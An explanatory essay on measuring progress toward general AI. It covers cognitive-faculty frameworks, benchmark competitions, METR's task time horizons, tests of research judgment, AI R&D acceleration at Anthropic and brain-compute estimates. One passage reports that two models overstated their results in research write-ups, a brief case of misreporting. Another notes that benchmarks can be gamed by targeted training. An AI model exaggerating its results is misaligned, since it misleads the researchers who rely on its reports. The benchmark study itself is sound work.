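Most people would fail that second standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. A system at the 49th percentile for attention and the 99th for everything else would count as having a significant weakness, although hardly anyone could match its profile.

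The two schemes also differ on tools. Hendrycks and colleagues complain of "capability contortions", in which a model uses a strength to cover for a missing ability. For example, it may keep weeks of material in its working text because it can't store memories, or search the web because it can't reliably recall facts. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, since that is what people will use. They acknowledge that a test of how well a system remembers history becomes a test of web searching if the system can go online.

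GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games with the help of notes it had written for itself. A tester could count such notes as memory or as a substitute for it, and that choice decides whether the newest models would still score zero for long-term memory storage. People keep diaries too, but somebody who remembered nothing except what was in their diary would have a serious disability. The fairest test may be whether the system behaves next week as if it had learned something today.

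### The Kaggle competition

DeepMind published its framework without scoring any real model, because good tests of several faculties didn't exist. In the blog post *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited the public to create the missing tests through Kaggle, a data-science competition website. Entrants could design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition, and compete for a share of $200,000.

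*AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, says the results came out on 1 June. One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, which measures whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The article repeats complaints from an online forum that AI had obviously written another winning entry. Those complaints are weak evidence, and a test written by AI could still be good.

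zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, describes a winner in the executive functions track. In one of its games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and then carried on building. Models found a second set of games, based on battles between creatures, even harder, but all five people who tried them thought they were trivial. Five people are a long way from the representative sample that DeepMind asked for. The competition produced some new tests, but it didn't produce a profile of any model.

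### Three tests from the clinic

Neuropsychologists already have tests that isolate particular abilities, which they use to assess patients. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* adapted three of them for ten models from 2025:

- In Raven's matrices, the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern.
- In the Wisconsin card test, they sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning.
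- In the spatial working memory test, they open boxes to find hidden tokens, and should avoid boxes that they already know to be empty.

The score for the box test is:

> Score = share of tokens found × (1 − avoidable errors ÷ valid guesses)

A player who finds six of eight tokens in 40 guesses, four of them pointless, scores 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675.

People averaged 0.96 on the easy picture version and 0.88 on the hard one. When they could see a record of their earlier moves, they scored about 0.98, so remembering was the difficult part for them. The models always had that record, because they would otherwise have no memory of previous turns, but several still scored close to zero on the hard picture version.

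The paper concludes that people struggle to remember information, while models struggle to use information they already have. But some of the models' failures may simply come from trouble reading the picture. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added a text description to the picture, although the text contained no new information.

Format made a similar difference in Raven's matrices. People solved 81% of the picture puzzles but about 44% of the puzzles written in symbols, while models generally did better with text. On the text versions of all three tests, the best models matched or beat the human range. A model's percentile for "reasoning" could therefore depend a lot on the puzzles' format, which is why DeepMind wants to test each faculty in several formats.

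The text puzzles had only nine human test-takers and the other two tests had 11, so the human figures are rough. All ten models are also now old. The study is more useful as a warning that one test can measure different abilities in a person and a machine. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to score lower on the versions of the tests that people found harder. The other eight models showed either no such pattern or the opposite pattern.

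### Rating the question instead of the test-taker

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced a method called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) summarizes. Researchers first take thousands of questions from public benchmarks and rate each one on a set of scales for how much of each mental ability or kind of knowledge a correct answer requires. They then run a model on the questions and see how its success changes as each demand rises. A statistical predictor can use that pattern to estimate whether the model will get a new question right.

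Here is an invented example with three scales:

| | Reasoning | Specialist knowledge | Amount to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1: name the product of an obscure chemical reaction | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Question 2: find two clauses that conflict in a 300-page contract | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Highest level at which the model usually succeeds | 4 | 5 | 3 |

We should expect the model to answer the chemistry question and fail the contract question, even though most people would find the second easier to understand. A single score for overall ability would not show this difference.

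The ratings can also show what a benchmark measures. A "reasoning" test is misnamed if its questions need a lot of specialist knowledge and very little reasoning. Because the scales are absolute, a question's rating, unlike a percentile, doesn't change when a new model comes out or a different group of people takes the test.

People still choose the scales, and they choose ones that make sense to people. But the predictor can learn from the results how much each demand matters, so nobody has to declare that memory counts for 10%. The method can also be tested in a way that a definition can't, because researchers would have a good reason to change the scales if the ratings didn't help predict how models do on new questions.

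### Objections to human categories

A more basic objection is that abilities which are distinct in people may not be distinct in a machine. Psychologists derived their categories from differences between people, who all have much the same kind of brain. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human thinking will be irrelevant to AI, and that AI will have abilities with no human equivalent. It already has some. For example, a language model takes in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, so DeepMind had to add "text perception" to a list of human faculties. zxsimon, who won a prize for a test of cognitive abilities, still finds it "weird" to say that language models have cognitive abilities.

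In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators should drop the idea of intelligence and ask how broadly and reliably a system performs, without assuming that some inner quality explains its success or that any fixed list of tasks can represent that quality. They give the example of an engineer who builds a robot to play handball and badminton, then finds that it can't play polo.

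Part of their evidence is that models' results on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't match their results on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, or on various practical tasks. This is evidence against using one puzzle test to measure everything, but much weaker evidence against a profile of ten abilities, whose makers also reject relying on a single test.

Dhar and colleagues want to look at how success falls as tasks get harder. Suppose system A always solves the five easiest of ten tasks, ranked from 1 to 10 in difficulty, and never solves the others, while system B solves each of the ten half the time. Both average 50%, but only A's result on each task is predictable. They measure generality as 1 divided by the spread of a system's successes across difficulty levels, which gives about 0.32 for A and 0.16 for B.

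The measure only makes sense for systems with similar averages. A system that solved all ten tasks every time would score 0.11 and appear to be the least general of the three. The measure also requires ranking tasks by difficulty, and Wang and colleagues found with their puzzles that the order of difficulty for different types of task can be opposite for people and models. Somebody also has to choose the tasks, which brings back the problem of weights in another form.

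Reliability is a more promising target. In the box test, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version, with a standard deviation of 0.38 across three identical runs, so a single run would have been a poor measure of its performance. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting it right ten times in a row. In November 2026, DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). It tests whether leading models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). DeepMind is also offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find more questions that the models get wrong.

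Defenders of human categories reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so any list of abilities has to be based on people. Burnell and colleagues add that their framework concerns what a system can do, not how it does it. For example, we can test whether a machine remembers information even if its memory works differently from ours.

A list of human abilities is the right checklist for judging whether an AI can do everything that people can, however the machine works inside, and a zero on it is a real gap. The list is a poor way to predict what a model will do next, because a model might pass a test of planning and still plan badly at work. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to show that such scores predict an AI's performance at work, as they do a person's. They say that anyone who wants to use a system for a particular job should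 also test it on that job.

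## Long tasks, research work and judgment

The evaluation group METR tests AI agents on software tasks that are close to real work. It rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, which ranges from a very short time to more than a working day. AI has improved very fast on these tasks. Results are much more mixed for research and other work where telling a good answer from a bad one takes a long time or requires an expert.

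### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the set of 228 tasks that METR used for most of 2026. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. To time the tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in two hours and another in eight counts as a four-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses estimates.

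METR runs each model on every task six times and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, much like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. In symbols:

> Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × doublings))

Here "doublings" is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach the horizon, and it is negative for tasks longer than the horizon. The slope describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

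If a model has a horizon of 16 hours and, for illustration, a slope of 0.6, its chance of success on a two-hour task is about 86%. Two hours is three doublings short of 16 hours, 0.6 × 3 is 1.8, and 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.8)) is about 0.86.

| Time a skilled person needs | Doublings to reach the horizon | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 7.6 | 99% |
| 2 hours | 3 | 86% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 65% |
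| 16 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 64 hours | −2 | 23% |

With these numbers, somebody who wanted an 80% chance of success would have to stick to tasks of about three hours, or about five minutes for a 99% chance. METR publishes 80% horizons alongside the 50% ones, but not 99% horizons, because measuring those would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

### The November 2026 update

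By spring the 228 tasks were too easy. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. From May, METR warned on its website that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours.

In November METR published results that included much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. They estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold each year. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR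 tested.

The 27-hour figure is close to a guess that Cotra, who works at METR, made in January. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably, and Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by December. On METR's new tasks, agents do still fail about half the time at roughly that length. But the guess was about the older, easier set, so it may have come close partly by accident.

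### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate seems more reliable than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with more realistic assumptions about the human times. For example, METR ignores failed human attempts, which makes some tasks look shorter than they are. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks alike shifts every model's horizon by the same proportion.

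An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler suspects that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, but couldn't test this without more data from METR.

The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its original 170 tasks with the 228 in January, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the tasks were the same. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so it isn't evidence that progress has become faster since January. An earlier post, *How to game the METR plot*, noted that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for the models of the time. Getting one or two more of them right could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon, and a company could achieve this by training on the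 subjects those tasks cover.

Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty for a machine rises steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between two minutes and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025, so much of the progress between them was in this easier range. METR's assumption fits much better above 30 minutes, where all the recent frontier models are.

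Better measurements will be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, frontier models would pass 32 hours within weeks.

### What a 27-hour horizon does not mean

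A model's 27-hour horizon describes how long the task would take a person, not how long the model works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every 27-hour task. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes a person evidently leaves out much of what makes it hard for a model.

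METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into shorter ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task, and sorting a million photographs into cats and dogs counts as a one-second task. A typical long task is fixing a complex program in which each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Success at such tasks is evidence of the ability to keep a plan going and recover from mistakes, which short exam questions can't show.

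METR's human testers had never seen the projects, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. Someone who had worked on the project for years might need 20 minutes. For this reason, METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can do a professional's daily work. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR's agents did worse on messier tasks. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

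### From test tasks to paid work

Paying customers judge work by more than whether it passes a test. METR asked maintainers of real software projects to review fixes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. All of the fixes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but METR's *Notes* reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of them. A fix can work and still be badly organised or create trouble later. The agents couldn't revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer normally would, so some of the rejected fixes were probably close to acceptable.

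OpenAI and Google have published figures on how AI performs in their own employees' work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these figures with METR's trend, using the length of job that AI completes 80% of the time. The lengths implied by METR's trend were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For example, if the trend implied ten hours, OpenAI's figure would be about 18 minutes.

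Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. The companies' staff also work on large systems that an AI may know little about, and they may give it their harder jobs. Still, a factor of 33 is too large to dismiss, and it shows that nobody should use METR's chart to predict when AI will be able to do a month of ordinary office work unsupervised. It doesn't show that the chart is wrong, despite Naam's title, because METR itself expects differences of that size between kinds of work.

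### Work without an answer key

METR's November update also included tasks that a program can't score. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

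The first result is striking because the task is so close to what the models do well. A model that can complete a day's programming can write the code for an evaluation. It is harder to think of a test that would reveal something researchers don't already know and that a model couldn't pass by a trick. But the judges design evaluations professionally, so their standard is high, and most first ideas for an experiment aren't much use anyway. To judge how badly the models did, we would need to know how many ideas from human researchers the same judges would have rejected.

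Grading philosophy doesn't require a new idea, only judging whether an existing argument works. But there is no answer key and philosophers often disagree, so the result depends on whose judgment counts as correct.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements, and could then change their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals, chosen partly because the researchers felt strongly about their ratings. A model has to pick the better proposal in each pair, so it would be right half the time by guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the official answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

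With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so Claude Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. People agreed on only about three quarters of the pairs, even after discussion and after the makers had filtered out many doubtful cases. The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would have turned out better, and nobody carried out the 184 projects to check.

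### Two tests of open-ended research

Research combines checkable work with judgment. A researcher has to choose a question and a method, do the engineering, and decide what the results mean. Two studies from 2026 had AI agents do all of these tasks.

In October Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a better way of training AI. Epoch compared their inventions with a method that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. These two had prior information about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of their ability to invent one.

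Both models had settled long-standing conjectures in mathematics, but that ability didn't carry over to a research problem in AI.

Inventing a training method is also a checkable task, since anyone can run the method and measure how well it works. But each check requires an expensive experiment, whereas a proof checker takes seconds or minutes. A system that can make thousands of attempts doesn't need good judgment about which to make, but one limited to a few dozen has to choose them well and interpret noisy results honestly. The models' exaggerated write-ups suggest that they did neither very well.

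*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both results. These researchers knew the questions better than anyone, but they also had their own answers in mind and might have judged a different approach too harshly. Two questions are far too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The study is useful because it shows that the agents failed at something other than engineering, which until recently would have been the obstacle.

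### Faster research at Anthropic

Agents were failing at research on their own, but they seem to have been speeding up the people who do it. In November METR published an investigation of Anthropic, based on internal data and interviews with staff. Its main finding is that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work is probably responsible for most of the acceleration (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*; RSI is recursive self-improvement, the idea of AI improving itself).

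Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates for its own models, including unreleased ones. That index is better at ranking models than at measuring how fast they improve, so a doubling in points per year is weaker evidence than it sounds. METR's judgment still deserves some weight, because METR saw the rest of the evidence and, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a substantial acceleration.

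If the finding is right, AI must be making individual researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, an essay written without access to the unredacted report. Models improve because companies use more computing power and researchers find better methods. If the two normally contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double total progress from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where those matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of researchers' work, so tripling that progress takes nine times as much work. Because the easiest discoveries go first, Cotra puts the current figure at roughly ten, with a lot of uncertainty.

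Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. This matches Cotra's figure, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it concluded that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence, partly because people are bad at answering such questions accurately. In another METR note, Thomas Kwa considers Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. He argues that this implies a researcher is more than twice as productive, but well short of eight times. A twelvefold increase in output would be surprising if it came only from code.

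METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives firmer evidence about a narrower question. In this small randomized pilot, people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Running time is easy to measure, though, so this is the kind of research task where AI should help most.

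The acceleration is consistent with the failures in Epoch's test, because people at Anthropic can still supply the judgment. A researcher who chooses the question and interprets the results can leave the rest to AI. But if those two tasks take a fifth of the researcher's time, the researcher can become at most five times as productive, even if AI does everything else instantly. A tenfold speed-up would require judgment to take no more than a tenth of the researcher's time, unless AI helps with that as well.

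Cheap labour can also replace some judgment. If one idea in ten works, a researcher who can test only one a month needs a good sense of which to try, while someone whose agents can test all ten can see which one works. This requires enough computing power to run the experiments. That requirement may explain why models with mediocre judgment could greatly speed up work at a company with many chips, but did badly when Epoch gave them a few thousand dollars.

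### A lasting limit or a lag

The case for a lasting limit starts with reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever led a model to success. It needs quick feedback on many attempts, but no program can check whether a research direction was worth choosing, and the real-world results may take years to appear. Human experts could grade the attempts instead, but producing just the 92 pairs in TASTE took a panel of researchers and several rounds of filtering, so this approach can't supply the millions of examples that the training needs.

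Measurements of progress fit this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. The proofs of 2026 are an extreme case of checkable work, since a computer could check every step. On this view, they are a poor guide to what AI will do in fields where nobody can build a checker, and Narayanan's distinction between closed and open domains will still matter however capable the models become.

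The opposing case is that judgment is improving too, but from a lower level. Kinniment and colleagues found that newer models did better on hard-to-score tasks, though they remained weaker at these than at coding. Developers can also turn some kinds of judgment into checkable tasks. For example, they could show a model two proposed experiments, ask which will work better, run both and reward the right answer. That would be slow and expensive, but a company with thousands of agents already runs a vast number of experiments and could keep the results as training data. People develop good taste in research without millions of examples, so it must be possible to learn it from far fewer. And if AI is already doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, researchers may find a better training method sooner than expected.

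Growth rates could help to settle the matter. A horizon that is 33 times shorter is only about five doublings behind. If horizons for messy work also double every 3.6 months, they lag by about a year and a half, and AI would match today's test results in ordinary office work around the middle of 2028. If they double only half as fast, the lag grows every year, even though AI is improving at both kinds of work.

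Naam's comparison gives some support to the slower rate. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than expected from extrapolating METR's chart. This is weak evidence because it covers only four months at one company. Employees may also have given AI harder jobs as the models improved, which would make the measured horizon grow more slowly than the underlying ability.

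## How much computation general intelligence needs

Predictions that extend benchmark results to other kinds of work have often been wrong. Some forecasters start instead from the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. They estimate how much computation a brain performs, then predict when machines will match it. By the central estimates, training a leading model already takes more computation than a brain performs in its first 30 years. Those models still lack some ordinary human abilities, so either the estimates are too low or machines need something besides computation.

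### Running a mind and training one

A FLOP is one step of arithmetic. FLOP/s measures how fast a chip computes, and FLOP measures the total computation it does. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or a million billion steps a second, performs about 10²⁰ FLOP in a day.

Inference compute is the computation a model needs each time somebody uses it, and training compute is the computation its developer uses to create it. Training takes far more computation than a single use because it involves running the model over and over and adjusting it along the way. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A computer that could run a human-level program might therefore have far too little computing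 power to train one.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He wanted to know how many FLOP/s would be *enough* to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. The minimum could be much lower. In Carlsmith's analogy, counting the bricks in an old bridge may show that 100,000 bricks are enough for a bridge, but not how few a better design would need.

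Carlsmith most trusts the mechanistic method, which counts signals between neurons. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP to calculate the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron will fire adds a similar amount. He thinks learning and the brain's other chemical signals probably don't add much, mainly because they are slower or less precise.

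The functional method estimates the computation needed to match the whole brain by scaling up from a program that imitates the work of one part. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, and at that speed the program would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. It isn't as good as a person, so Carlsmith's middle estimate multiplies this by 100. He then assumes that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain. Scaling up gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls both the factor of 100 and the 1% "very made-up".

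The limit method calculates the most computation an ideal computer could do with as much power as the brain uses. The communication method compares how fast signals move through brains and supercomputers, assuming that a machine with similar signal traffic to the brain does a similar amount of computation.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
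| Functional (visual cortex) | An image classifier | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Functional (retina) | Programs that imitate the back of the eye | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Limit | The brain's power supply | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Traffic between neurons | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, with less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. According to Erdil, a single H100, a chip that many AI companies use, has about as much processing power as a brain.

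The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, since several of them depend on guesses that could be wrong by a factor of 100. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards lower figures. Besides arithmetic, simulating a brain can take a lot of memory. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated one, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its connections, so the program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step.

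### Why other estimates are so far apart

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects published estimates of the brain's computing performance that span 16 orders of magnitude, from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s.

Some of the disagreement comes from estimating different things. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed to *simulate* a brain, which depended on the level of detail. According to AI Impacts' summary, simulating a network of firing neurons would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the electrical behaviour within cells 10²², and the cells' chemistry 10²⁵. But simulating a pocket calculator atom by atom would take vastly more computation than the sums it does. The higher figures are relevant to general intelligence only if thinking depends on those details in a way no simpler program could reproduce. Carlsmith's impression was that most experts with a view on the matter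 doubted this, but nobody has shown that they are right.

Estimates that address the same question can still differ widely because their uncertainties multiply. In the mechanistic method, the number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of 10, the firing rate by another factor of 10, and the computation per signal by a factor of 100. Together these give a factor of 10,000, which accounts for the full range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

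A neuron may also do more than these simple models capture. One research group trained a neural network to predict the behaviour of a single neuron, and simulating a whole brain with such networks might take 10²¹ FLOP/s. However, another way of imitating a neuron may need less computation. Carlsmith finds the reasons to expect a lower figure more convincing, because neurons are noisy and often redundant, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch.

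### The computation in a human childhood

To estimate the cost of *training* a mind, Erdil treats growing up as a training run:

> Lifetime computation = number of synapses × firings per second × seconds

He assumes the human brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each of which fires 1 to 100 times a second and does about one operation each time. This gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. A person has lived about a billion (10⁹) seconds by age 32, so the brain's total by then is 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

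Erdil assumes a higher firing rate for neurons than Carlsmith, but less computation each time a neuron fires, so their ranges overlap. The same multiplication works for any estimate of the brain's speed.

| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | Total over a billion seconds (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ (bottom of the mechanistic range) | 10²² |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central figure) | 10²⁴ |
| 10¹⁷ (top of the mechanistic range) | 10²⁶ |
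| 10²¹ (Carlsmith thinks a higher figure unlikely) | 10³⁰ |

The choice of age hardly matters. Stopping at 16 would halve the total, while the brain's speed is uncertain by a factor of thousands.

If the estimate of the brain's speed is right, every healthy child develops general intelligence with about this much computation. So at least one method of learning can work with that much, but nobody knows how to program that method into a computer.

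### Whether to count evolution

A newborn also benefits from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. The largest disagreement about training computation is whether to include the computation that went into evolution.

The argument for leaving out evolution's computation is the genome bottleneck. Erdil points out that genes hold far too little information to specify the strengths of the brain's connections. Because people share so much of their DNA, one person's genome compresses to about 4 megabytes, roughly the size of a million words of plain text. Humans also share a good deal of DNA with plants, which have no nervous system. Evolution supplied only a design and a way of learning, so each child has to do the training again.

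But a short recipe can take a very long time to find, just as a safe's combination can take hours to guess even though it is only a few digits long. The human genome is evidence that the design and way of learning AI researchers are looking for can be compact, but not that they are easy to find.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts this and treats the search as a separate requirement. On his account, the following would be enough to match a person at any mental task:

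- 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run the system
- 10²⁴ FLOP to train it
- as much training data as a person receives
- a learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, which an evolutionary search could find with much less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP

The last figure is a physical upper limit on the useful computation that could have happened during evolution. In early 2025, Erdil thought that for most tasks, developers had everything on the list except the algorithm.

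Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, had earlier estimated that evolution took about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She estimated that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment in the past billion years together performed about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, and multiplied that rate by the number of seconds in a billion years, a little over 10¹⁶. Her total is 10¹⁷ times the central estimate for a human lifetime.

Engineers should be able to search much more efficiently than evolution did. Natural selection tests a design by waiting to see whether an animal has offspring, and for most of that billion years it favoured sharper teeth and better digestion as much as better learning. An engineer can test an idea on a small model in an afternoon and copy whatever works. On the other hand, intelligence may have evolved here by luck. Only an intelligent species can ask how long the process took, so we would find a success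 in our own history even if such successes were extremely rare.

Erdil handles this uncertainty by treating each power of ten as equally likely to be the amount needed. He guesses that AI developers had spent between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP in total by early 2025, which leaves 15 to 19 powers of ten between that total and the ceiling. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three more. Three out of 15 gives a 20% chance of finding the right algorithm, which he halves in case the whole approach is wrong. He says the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. Spreading the odds evenly is a way to reason when we know almost nothing about the answer, so the 10% deserves little weight as a forecast.

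### Kurzweil's forecast and Cotra's biological anchors

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs around 10¹⁶ operations per second. As Erdil recounts, Kurzweil combined this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2029. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson instead asked AI experts how far the field had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, and extrapolated that reaching it would take a century or more.

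At the end of 2026, Kurzweil's date looks much more plausible than Hanson's. But a correct date wouldn't show that his reasoning was sound. Kurzweil estimated the hardware needed to *run* a mind, and some computers were powerful enough long before any program came close to human-level ability. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 40 times Kurzweil's figure for the brain.

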